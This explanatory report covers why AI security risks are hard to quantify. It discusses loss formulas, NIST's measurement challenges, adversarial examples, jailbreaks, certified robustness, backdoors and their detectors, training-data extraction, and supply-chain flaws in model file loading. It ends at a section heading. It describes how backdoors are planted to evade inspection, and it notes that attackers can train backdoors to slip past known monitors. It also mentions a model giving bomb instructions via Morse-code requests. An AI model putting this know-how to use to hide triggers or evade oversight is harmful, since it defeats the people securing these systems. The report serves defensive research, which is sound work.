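# Why AI Security Risks Are Hard to Measure

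## What is an AI security risk, and what would it take to measure one?

AI security deals with deliberate attacks on AI systems. An attacker may prompt a chatbot to reveal private records, plant misleading examples in a model's training data, or hide malicious code in a library that AI projects install. An AI security risk is the likelihood that someone deliberately causes harm through such a system, combined with the size of that harm. Companies, insurers and governments want to quantify these risks, mostly to decide whether to deploy a system and how much to spend on defending it. Good numbers are scarce, partly because of how organisations build AI systems.

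### From data to a working system

A hypothetical assistant that reads a small firm's email and drafts replies would be built on a language model. The company that trains the model collects a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Training software gives the model a passage, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual fragment. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, by a tiny amount in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights contain whatever the model has learned, and the company saves them in a file. No programmer writes the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably work it out by inspecting the weights.

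This long first round of training is called pretraining. It often takes more data and computing power than any other stage, and web-scale datasets are hard to curate, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities written with input from more than 100 conference participants. The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses some requests. After testing the model, the company releases it or sells access to it.

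A file of model weights does nothing on its own. To turn it into an email assistant, a second firm might connect the model to a mailbox and add standing instructions, a search function over old messages, and permission to send replies. If an accounting office buys the assistant, the model then processes whatever strangers email to the office. Song and colleagues use "AI model" to mean only the program that turns inputs into outputs, and "AI system" to mean one or more models together with interfaces, filters and other parts. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories stress that the AI is only one component of a larger system, and they trace attacks that enter through the other components.

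In this story, the producer trains the model, the developer builds an application on it, and the consumer buys or uses the application, though a large company may do all three. Each organisation can inspect different parts of the system, and the accounting office can inspect very little.

Attacks can reach the assistant through the trained model, the software that trains and runs it (the training software stack, which includes drivers, libraries and file formats), or the data it takes in, including both the text it learned from and the emails it processes. Smith and Ingram use five categories: learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Their run-time environments fit under software. Hardware attacks, such as copying a model from unencrypted traffic to and from a graphics processor, tend to require physical access or involvement in making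 the chips, and are probably a smaller worry for an accounting office.

An AI system also goes through design, data collection, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment, operation and retirement. Attackers find different openings at different stages, so a risk estimate from one stage can be out of date by the next.

### Attacks and accidents

*Framing Risk* (2023), a section of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Song and colleagues likewise describe risk in terms of likelihood and severity. With a security risk, someone causes the harm deliberately, which changes the measurement problem.

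Suppose the email assistant mishandles one message in 10,000. If the office receives 100 messages a day and the failures are random, one occurs about every 100 days, probably on a harmless message. But if someone discovers which wording triggers the failure, they can send it every morning, and the failure rate for those messages is close to 100%. A test on a random sample of ordinary mail would still put the rate at 0.01%. Average performance is a poor guide to security because attackers look for the rare cases in which a system fails.

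Documented cases are similar. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known experiment from 2013 in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a school bus, and an image classifier then labelled it an ostrich. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Almost no ordinary customer writes in Morse code, so a test made up of typical conversations would have missed the flaw however many it contained. NIST's *Measure*, the measurement section of a companion playbook, recommends looking beyond scores averaged across test cases to pockets of failure that could be damaging.

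An AI system can also do harm with no attacker involved. As MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, a technically secure system may still produce wrong outputs or take unsafe actions. NIST is considering incident guidance in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the workshop report behind these plans, separates attacks on AI systems from other harms in the same way. (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, where they used to write "AI"; Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the executive order of 29 September 2026 that caused the change.)

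The distinction is harder to apply in an investigation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Conventional monitoring may also miss a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model reads. If the assistant sends a client list to a stranger, the office may never learn whether someone caused it deliberately.

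Any estimate of security risk depends on a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and how much effort they can spend. Smith and Ingram observe that most published attacks on models depend on computing gradients, which show how small changes to an input shift the model's output. Intruders who already have access to the computers around the model often have more practical ways to get the same effect. An assessment that considers only gradient-based attacks may therefore badly misjudge how difficult an attack would be.

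Smith and Ingram also describe a change in attackers' goals. Attackers traditionally sought access, higher privileges and data to steal. Those who target an AI system may try to slow it down, flood its operators with false alarms or make its answers less accurate. A victim could easily blame this kind of damage on a mediocre product, and would have trouble estimating its cost even after finding the cause.

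Criminals can also use AI against other targets, which is a separate subject. In its draft guidance, NIST also distinguishes securing AI systems from preparing for AI-enabled threats (Farmer, 2026, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*).

### Putting a price on the risk

Executives have to weigh technical risks against fires, lawsuits and lost customers, so they want them in comparable terms. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) presents a draft guide with this purpose, which covers AI along with other information technology and asks organisations to quantify risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. The simplest financial version multiplies three factors:

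**expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success**

In an invented example, attackers make 200 attempts a year on the accounting office, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000. That gives four successes and an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If the success rate is really 20%, there are 40 successes and the expected loss is $2 million, so a tenfold error in one factor causes a tenfold error in the result.

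The errors also multiply. Suppose the office can only place the number of attempts per year between 50 and 800, the success rate between 2% and 20%, and the loss per success between $10,000 and $250,000. The lowest combination gives $10,000 a year and the highest gives $40 million, a range of 4,000 to one. If a test then fixes the success rate at exactly 2%, the range is still $10,000 to $4 million, or 400 to one, because the other two factors are as uncertain as before. The estimate is at least as uncertain as its least certain factor, so measuring the other factors more precisely improves it little.

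The formula would have problems even with exact inputs. An expected loss of $200,000 a year could mean four incidents of $50,000 every year, or a one-in-ten chance each year of a single $2 million incident. The formula treats these as equal, but a small office might survive the four smaller incidents and go bankrupt after the large one. The factors also influence each other. When an attack works, its inventor repeats it and others copy it, so a higher success rate tends to bring more attempts. Last year's figures can then be a very poor guide to current risk, even if the office recorded them correctly.

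Some harms cannot be given a dollar figure. Song and colleagues find insurers' methods very useful for risks that are easily tied to monetary damage, but add that these methods can miss risks that arise from interactions between other risks or from systemic factors that are hard to quantify. A flaw in one widely used model could plausibly be such a risk, since it would affect thousands of customers at once.

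### What people mean by "measuring"

People use "measuring" for at least three different tasks, and much confusion comes from mistaking the result of one for that of another.

Finding vulnerabilities means searching a system for properties that an attacker can use. For example, a tester might discover that the email assistant follows instructions hidden in an incoming invoice. This work produces a list of flaws for the developer to repair, but it does not provide any of the three factors in the formula.

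To measure how often attacks succeed, a tester repeats a known kind of attack under set conditions. For example, the tester might send 500 doctored invoices in different wordings. If the assistant obeys ten of them, the success rate is 2%. That figure estimates the middle factor of the formula only for those wordings, that version of the assistant and that tester's effort. The test doesn't show whether a criminal who spent six months on the attack would succeed at the same rate.

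Estimating likelihood and loss requires facts that testing the model can't provide, such as how many people will try this against accounting offices, what they would gain, and what the office would lose. A producer who has never heard of the accounting office can't know what its client list is worth.

So a statement like "we measured the risk" raises the question of what was measured. A developer may have fixed thirty vulnerabilities and run an excellent test but still have no basis for estimating yearly losses.

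### NIST's seven challenges

The best-known official account of why AI risks are hard to measure is a short list in NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported in February that the Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications", and that banking and software associations had asked the department to keep the framework's core structure. No revised text seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the 2023 list remains current.

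The framework covers every kind of harm from AI, including threats to civil liberties and damage to the environment, and its list was not written with attackers particularly in mind. The right-hand column below applies the list to the email assistant.

| Challenge | What NIST means by it | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party components | Outside software, hardware and data bring their own risks, and suppliers may use different metrics or keep them private | The office relies on a developer, who relies on a producer |
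| Emergent risks | New risks appear, and organisations need ways to identify and track them | Someone invents an attack that no test included |
| Reliable metrics | Experts do not agree on robust, verifiable methods of measurement | Two vendors' security scores may not be comparable |
| Lifecycle stage | Early and late measurements can differ, and some risks stay latent | An update adds permission to send mail after testing ends |
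| Real-world settings | Laboratory results may differ from results in operation | Testers use tidy sample mail, while the office receives anything |
| Inscrutability | Opaque models, poor documentation and inherent uncertainty hinder assessment | Nobody can inspect the weights and rule out hidden behaviour |
| Human baseline | A system that replaces human work needs comparison with people, who do the work differently | A clerk can fall for a fake invoice too |

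The lack of reliable metrics probably affects security most. NIST warns that people can oversimplify measurements, game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. Song and colleagues write that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They add that a test may measure skill at taking tests instead of the ability it is meant to measure, and that its results may not carry over to real use.

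Defences are no easier to measure. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025) describes a NIST report that found a shortage of reliable benchmarks for judging whether protections work. According to that report, a protection's effectiveness also depends on how well it holds against unforeseen attacks. This is hard to test, because a benchmark can contain only attacks that somebody has thought of. It also makes the "emergent risks" entry matter much more in security than in, for example, accuracy testing, where nobody is deliberately trying to cause new kinds of failure.

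NIST has not yet solved this problem. Its AI centre asked industry and researchers to submit methods of measuring the security of agents (AI systems that plan and take actions by themselves) by March 2026, in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. In August, NIST published a draft on evaluation in general. NIST's announcement of the draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), notes that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between applications, which suggests that a single security score is not close.

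Third-party components and real-world settings also make risk hard to measure, and each adds to the difficulty of the other. A producer can test a model thoroughly and publish the results, but a developer may then give the model access to a mailbox where the consumer keeps information worth stealing. NIST observes that organisations that train models often have no information about how others will use them, and that those who deploy a model may not recognise that their use carries different risks. The producer may therefore have the best evidence on the success rate in the formula, and the consumer the best evidence on the loss, while none of the parties can see all the attempts.

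An engineer can rule out some kinds of failure in a door lock by examining its mechanism, but a model's inner workings are hard to interpret, so testers mostly have to try inputs and observe the outputs. This kind of testing can show that a flaw exists far more easily than it can show that none does. Song and colleagues conclude that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

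The human baseline is the least relevant to security. Knowing whether the assistant is worse than a clerk helps the office decide whether to buy it, but doesn't change the expected loss from attacks. However, a trick that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on all of them, while a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next.

None of the list's seven entries mentions an opponent who reacts to the measurement, which is a gap for security. The agency's work on attacks partly fills it. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) opened for comment until 18 December classifies attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are roughly the ingredients of a threat model. The taxonomy gives testers a common language for describing attackers, but it does not provide the number of attackers or their budgets.

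NIST also cautions that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. If one factor in the formula is unknown, the risk is unknown too. A vendor therefore cannot offer an absence of measured attacks as proof of safety, and a researcher cannot show that a model's users face large losses just by breaking the model in a laboratory.

An organisation can still act sensibly when it cannot measure a risk. In its playbook, NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure and to justify the omission. Sometimes they can also cap a factor they cannot estimate. Suppose the accounting office lets the assistant approve payments of up to $1,000 each and gives it no other way to cause a loss. If attackers make 200 attempts, each for one payment, and all of them succeed, the office loses $200,000, the same figure as in the first calculation. The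 office can calculate this maximum loss without knowing the success rate.

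## How does the model itself create risk?

The accounting office can calculate its maximum loss because the payment limit is an ordinary rule that a programmer can write in code. A reviewer can compare that code with the written requirement and report any mismatch as a fault. The reviewer has neither readable code nor a complete requirement for the model inside the assistant.

### Behaviour without a specification

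A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number represents a rule such as "never forward the client list". In *SAFE-AI*, a guide by the US research organisation MITRE to securing AI systems, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that security assessors used to conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways to sabotage a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model file, which a malware scanner can look for. An attacker can also change what the model has learned so that it behaves differently when a certain phrase appears in its input, which leaves no malicious code for a scanner to find.

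The missing requirement is probably the deeper problem. A developer can instruct the email assistant to be helpful and to protect confidential information, but they don't settle every case. Suppose a stranger writes that she is a client's new bookkeeper and asks for last month's invoice number. Two competent testers could easily disagree about whether answering her is a fault. Better tools for interpreting weights might eventually show why the assistant answered, but they wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

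### Adversarial examples

For some tasks, researchers can get around the missing specification by comparing a model with itself. They take an input x, such as the photograph of a school bus from the 2013 experiment, and add a change d that is too faint to matter to a person. The picture still shows a school bus, so if the model's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The altered input x + d is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

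**size of d ≤ e, and the model's answer for x + d differs from its answer for x**

The tester chooses the limit e and how to measure size. One common measure is the largest change to any pixel value. Another is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker who has the weights can find d with the same mathematics that trained the model. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed examples. In the fast gradient sign method, which Smith and Ingram describe, the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by e in the direction that increases the error. An attacker without the weights can send the model many slightly different inputs and work out from the answers where the label changes.

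Such faint changes are enough because their effects can add up across many pixels. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, add up the results, and choose a label according to whether the total is positive. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by 0.008, about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.008 = 1.2. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.003. The attacker therefore gets nearly 400 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Real networks are far more complicated, but many behave similarly enough for the method to work when the input changes only slightly. A developer would learn very little about this weakness by adding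 random noise to test images.

### Jailbreaks

The closest counterpart in language models is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker might reword a forbidden request, put it inside a story, or encode it, until the model no longer refuses.

The definition of an adversarial example doesn't carry over to text, because people don't agree on what counts as a small change to a text. Removing "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the meaning, so the assistant should respond differently. Rewriting a request in Morse code changes every character but keeps the meaning, so the response should stay the same. A tester who counts edits gets both cases wrong. Measuring the change in meaning would be better, but human and automated judges of meaning both make mistakes.

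The correct answer is also less clear than it is for the photograph of the bus, because whether a model should answer a question about toxic chemicals may depend on who is asking and how much detail they want. Testers therefore have to decide for themselves which outputs count as successful jailbreaks, so they can get different results from the same transcripts.

### Certified robustness

The best answer to adversarial examples is a mathematical guarantee, because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2019. It makes many copies of the input x and adds random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. It then runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label.

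Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

**R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For a probability of 0.9 it is about 1.28, and for 0.1 it is about −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

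The proof works because changing x by d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with s, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the vote must stay the same whatever the classifier does. The formula gives the smallest distance at which the outcome of the vote could change in the worst case.

A radius of 0.64 is small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over an image with 150,000 pixel values, the guarantee holds only if each value moves by less than half a brightness level. Repainting 100 colour pixels from black to white is a change of length 17, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a tiny sticker.

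The radius is hard to enlarge. Adding more noise makes the images harder to classify, and using more copies increases the radius only slowly. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the software can certify a radius of about 1.2 with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to only about 1.9. The guarantee also covers only the label's stability, so a wrong label can be certified too.

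Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that smoothing works even on a classifier designed by a malicious trainer, as long as the attacker's changes to the input are much smaller than the noise it adds. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare larger changes, and the noise needed to counter those may make the classifier useless.

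Language models are harder to certify because text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), and noise can't be added to a word in small amounts. Software can delete words at random instead, and the certificate then covers a certain number of inserted words. Suppose a spam filter makes many copies of an email, deletes each word with a probability of 90%, classifies what is left and takes a majority vote. For the original email, 95% of the copies are classified as spam. The spammer then inserts six words. In 53% of the new copies, all six are deleted. These copies look just like copies of the original, so 95% of them are still classified as spam. That makes at least 50.5% of all copies, which is just enough for a majority. With seven inserted words, the guaranteed share falls below half, so the certificate covers at most six.

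The filter has to classify every email from a tenth of its text to get this protection against six words. The certificate doesn't cover a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request. The vote also requires a short list of possible answers, and two good replies to the same email may share no sentences. This kind of guarantee therefore suits a filter that chooses between "allow" and "block" much better than an assistant that writes prose.

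### Why testing rarely finds a backdoor

The attacks above work on models whose producers trained them honestly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually through the training data or by changing the weights, and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible triggers. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 300 million years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which isn't always easy without a specification.

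The count is somewhat too pessimistic because words other than those used in training can often activate the same backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that such words also produced the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If each of the five tokens had 100 working substitutes, 10¹⁰ sequences would activate the backdoor, but a random guess would still succeed only once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

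The search becomes easy if a fragment of the trigger is enough to cause the planted behaviour, since a tester can try 100,000 tokens one at a time. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests small add-on files that modify image generators this way, and finds that most trigger fragments and many similar tokens can cause the behaviour. Attackers can respond by training the model to ignore fragments and similar tokens. One published attack trains the model to react only when one phrase appears in the developer's standing instructions and another appears in the user's message.

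### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a skilled enough inspector could always find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

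Their definition compares two training procedures. An honest procedure produces a normal model, while a malicious one produces a model and a key that can be used to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model. As is usual in cryptography, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

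The paper contains two main constructions. The first uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The malicious trainer adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. This works with every training procedure and requires only that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers accept. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

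A tester who can only send inputs to the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Seeing other people use the backdoor doesn't help, because each new message needs its own signature. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature-checking component but still could not produce a working trigger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from inspectors who can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a much simpler model, a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, which contain a hidden pattern that matches the key. For one version of the construction, finding the pattern is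 as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer encryption methods also rely on. One practical weakness is that the trigger adds the same key to every input, so someone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the key and reuse the backdoor.

Modern language models have many layers, and producers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that a typical attacker plants one. Their result still means that a bank can't treat a clean inspection as proof that an untrusted trainer was honest.

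The attacker in these proofs also controls the training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines a weaker attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model the secret rule that separates triggers from other inputs, a defender can learn the rule by running the same procedure, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

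Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender must already have examples of triggers, and Kaneko's theorem provides no way to get them. The theorem also covers only how to reconstruct a trigger rule, not how to tell whether a model has a backdoor at all.

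### What detectors achieve

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, with NIST as a testing partner. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluators trained clean and backdoored models for each round, released some of them, and kept the rest on a closed server. Research teams submitted detectors to estimate the probability that each withheld model had a backdoor.

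Two designs for backdoor detectors dominated. Weight analysis looks for statistical patterns in a model's weights that separate backdoored models from clean ones. It works best on small models when the detector has reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches, usually by following gradients, for an input that reliably causes suspicious behaviour, and a successful search counts as evidence of a backdoor. It needs much more computing power than weight analysis but lost less of its effectiveness as models grew.

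The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for six of the rounds.

| Task of the models | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
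| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is surprising, since the same report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. Much of the explanation is that the models in that round were fairly small and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. BAIT, one of the two detectors with a perfect score in the table, exploits the fixed response. Once a backdoored model has produced the first token of its planted response, it tends to produce the rest with very high probability, whatever the prompt was about. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and looks for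 continuations with suspiciously high probability. This avoids searching through 10²⁵ triggers, but BAIT would have much less to detect if a backdoor had no fixed response.

The evaluators also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar test typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05, so weak backdoors are not always harder to find. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once in many attempts may still accept a weak backdoor.

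AUC doesn't show how many clean models a detector would flag in practice. Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge and say one cause is that clean models often learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. Flagging a model with such a shortcut is a mistake if the detector is meant to find sabotage, but it may reveal a real vulnerability.

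*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, which searches for backdoors in a different way. It relies on findings that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and that they show unusual internal patterns when the trigger is present. The scanner gets the model to output memorised text, picks out recurring fragments as possible triggers, and ranks them by how strongly they produce those patterns. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

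*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a planted fixed response. On a harder task, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT.

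Testing a scanner on 13 clean models is not enough to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose a public collection holds 10,000 models and ten of them have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors finds about nine. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 clean models, so only about one flagged model in twelve has a backdoor.

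The scanner's first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether letting a model write freely would reveal a planted backdoor, which reacted to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment covered only the sampling step, so it doesn't give a detection rate for Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. Using another method, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers defined by meaning only in toy models and failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew the planted behaviour in advance.

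A monitor that watches a model's internal activity might detect a backdoor when it activates. Reese and colleagues trained simple detectors of this kind on 40 language models and got an average AUC of 0.935, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models with one and eight billion weights. But in both cases, the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to build the detector. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites monitors that scored above 0.99 without using known triggers, though these were also tested on models that researchers had backdoored themselves. The paper warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known monitor.

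### Memorised training data

A model can also cause harm by revealing its training data. General knowledge of language is enough to predict most sentences in that data, but not a phone number. To predict the digits reliably, the model has to store them, which is more likely if the number appears in the data many times.

To test for memorisation, a tester can give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it continues with the original words. The tester can also let it write freely many thousands of times and search the output for passages from the training data. Attackers usually don't have that data, but they can still look for passages to which the model assigns unusually high confidence. Smith and Ingram describe how attackers use confidence scores to judge whether a particular record was in the training set. They also reproduce a 2015 attack that reconstructed recognisable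 faces from a facial recognition model.

An extraction test gives a lower bound on what a model has stored. If a tester extracts 95 private records that the model couldn't have guessed, the model has stored at least 95. Records that didn't appear may be absent, or they may need a different prompt or more attempts. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 records, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one output. A tester who collects 100,000 outputs will find about 95 of them, while an attacker who collects ten million will find practically all 1,000. Better prompts can also extract more records, and nobody knows what the best prompts are.

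Kressel and colleagues use a cautious rule that doesn't require measuring memorisation. If a model runs locally and its weights don't change while it processes sensitive information, it can't leak that information later as a direct result. If its weights do change, its owner should assume the model now contains the information and protect it accordingly. So if a developer fine-tunes the email assistant on the accounting office's correspondence, the office should guard the resulting file as carefully as the correspondence, even if an extraction test finds nothing.

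## How does the software that trains and runs models create risk?

The developer of the email assistant probably wrote only a small part of the software that loads and runs its model. The rest comes in packages that strangers publish for anyone to install, and many of these install further packages. An attacker who alters one of these packages may be able to steal the client list without fooling the model.

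### What each layer can reach

The damage a compromised program can do depends mostly on what it has permission to access. The table covers the stack roughly in order from the hardware to the application.

| Layer | Its job | What a compromised copy could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator driver | Passes work from the operating system to the graphics processor | Usually the whole machine, because part of the driver runs in the core of the operating system |
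| Framework, such as PyTorch | Does the mathematics of training and prediction | Everything that the user who started the job can read or change, including the weights |
| Data loader | Selects, mixes and supplies training examples | The training data, and often the passwords for the storage that holds it |
| File-format library | Saves and opens models | Whatever the program that opens the file can reach |
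| Inference server | Runs the finished model for its users | The weights, and every prompt and answer |
| Gateway | Passes requests to models from different companies | The access keys for all those companies, and the requests themselves |

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes how a data loader might be set, for example, to draw 80% of the training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who secretly changed those percentages could shift the model's behaviour without altering any documents. The guide also warns that precompiled files for accelerators may contain compromised code, and compiled code is much harder to review than source code.

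Programs often run with more permissions than they need, so a flaw in a minor library can be as serious as one in a driver. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library, that could let an attacker run code with root privileges (full control of the machine) when someone loads a saved model. Daily Security Review's *Critical Remote Code Execution Flaws Found in AI Inference Engines* reports flaws in inference servers that also come from loading stored data unsafely.

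These flaws are easier to deal with than adversarial examples because a programmer can find the mistake in the code and patch it. However, the patch protects only those who install it, and a developer may not know that the assistant contains the library.

### Opening a model file can run code

Some model file formats store instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, for example, stores a small program for rebuilding the saved model, and Python runs that program when it loads the file. An attacker can write the program to do anything the user can do, such as copying passwords to another computer.

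Software makers have responded with safer formats and settings. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the safetensors format can hold only weights and descriptive data, called metadata. PyTorch, whose files contain pickles, now loads only the weights by default.

A program can't run a model from its weights alone. It also needs settings, such as the type and arrangement of the layers, which developers often put in the model file's metadata or in a separate configuration file. In April 2025, Unit 42 warned NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple that three of their libraries could execute such settings as code. All three pass the settings to Hydra, a configuration tool that reads a name and builds the component with that name. The libraries' programmers expected only the names of their own components, but Hydra accepts the name of any function that Python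 can call. An attacker could therefore run code through a file whose format was designed to prevent code execution.

| Library | Publisher | Severity score | Use on the Hugging Face model hub | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | 7.8 | More than 700 models in its format | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | 9.8 | Hundreds of thousands of model downloads | July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Apple and a Swiss university | None reported | Tens of thousands of model downloads | June 2025 |

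The scores come from TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*. They rate how severe a flaw is out of ten, not how likely someone is to exploit it. TechRadar calls the Salesforce flaw critical, while Unit 42 rates it only as "High".

Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden functions, which Unit 42 considers easy to evade because Python code can reach the same function under several names. NVIDIA's fix is stronger because NeMo now accepts only names from approved packages and then checks that the component it gets is of an expected type.

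Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws as of December 2025, but the NeMo flaw had probably existed since at least 2020, and for most of that time nobody knew to look for such files. Models that use the three libraries have been downloaded tens of millions of times, according to Unit 42, but this doesn't show how many machines are vulnerable, since one person may download a model many times and others may run a patched version. It is also hard to estimate how many libraries have similar flaws. Unit 42 counted over 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way, but a library can use Hydra safely.

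### Searching model hubs for malicious files

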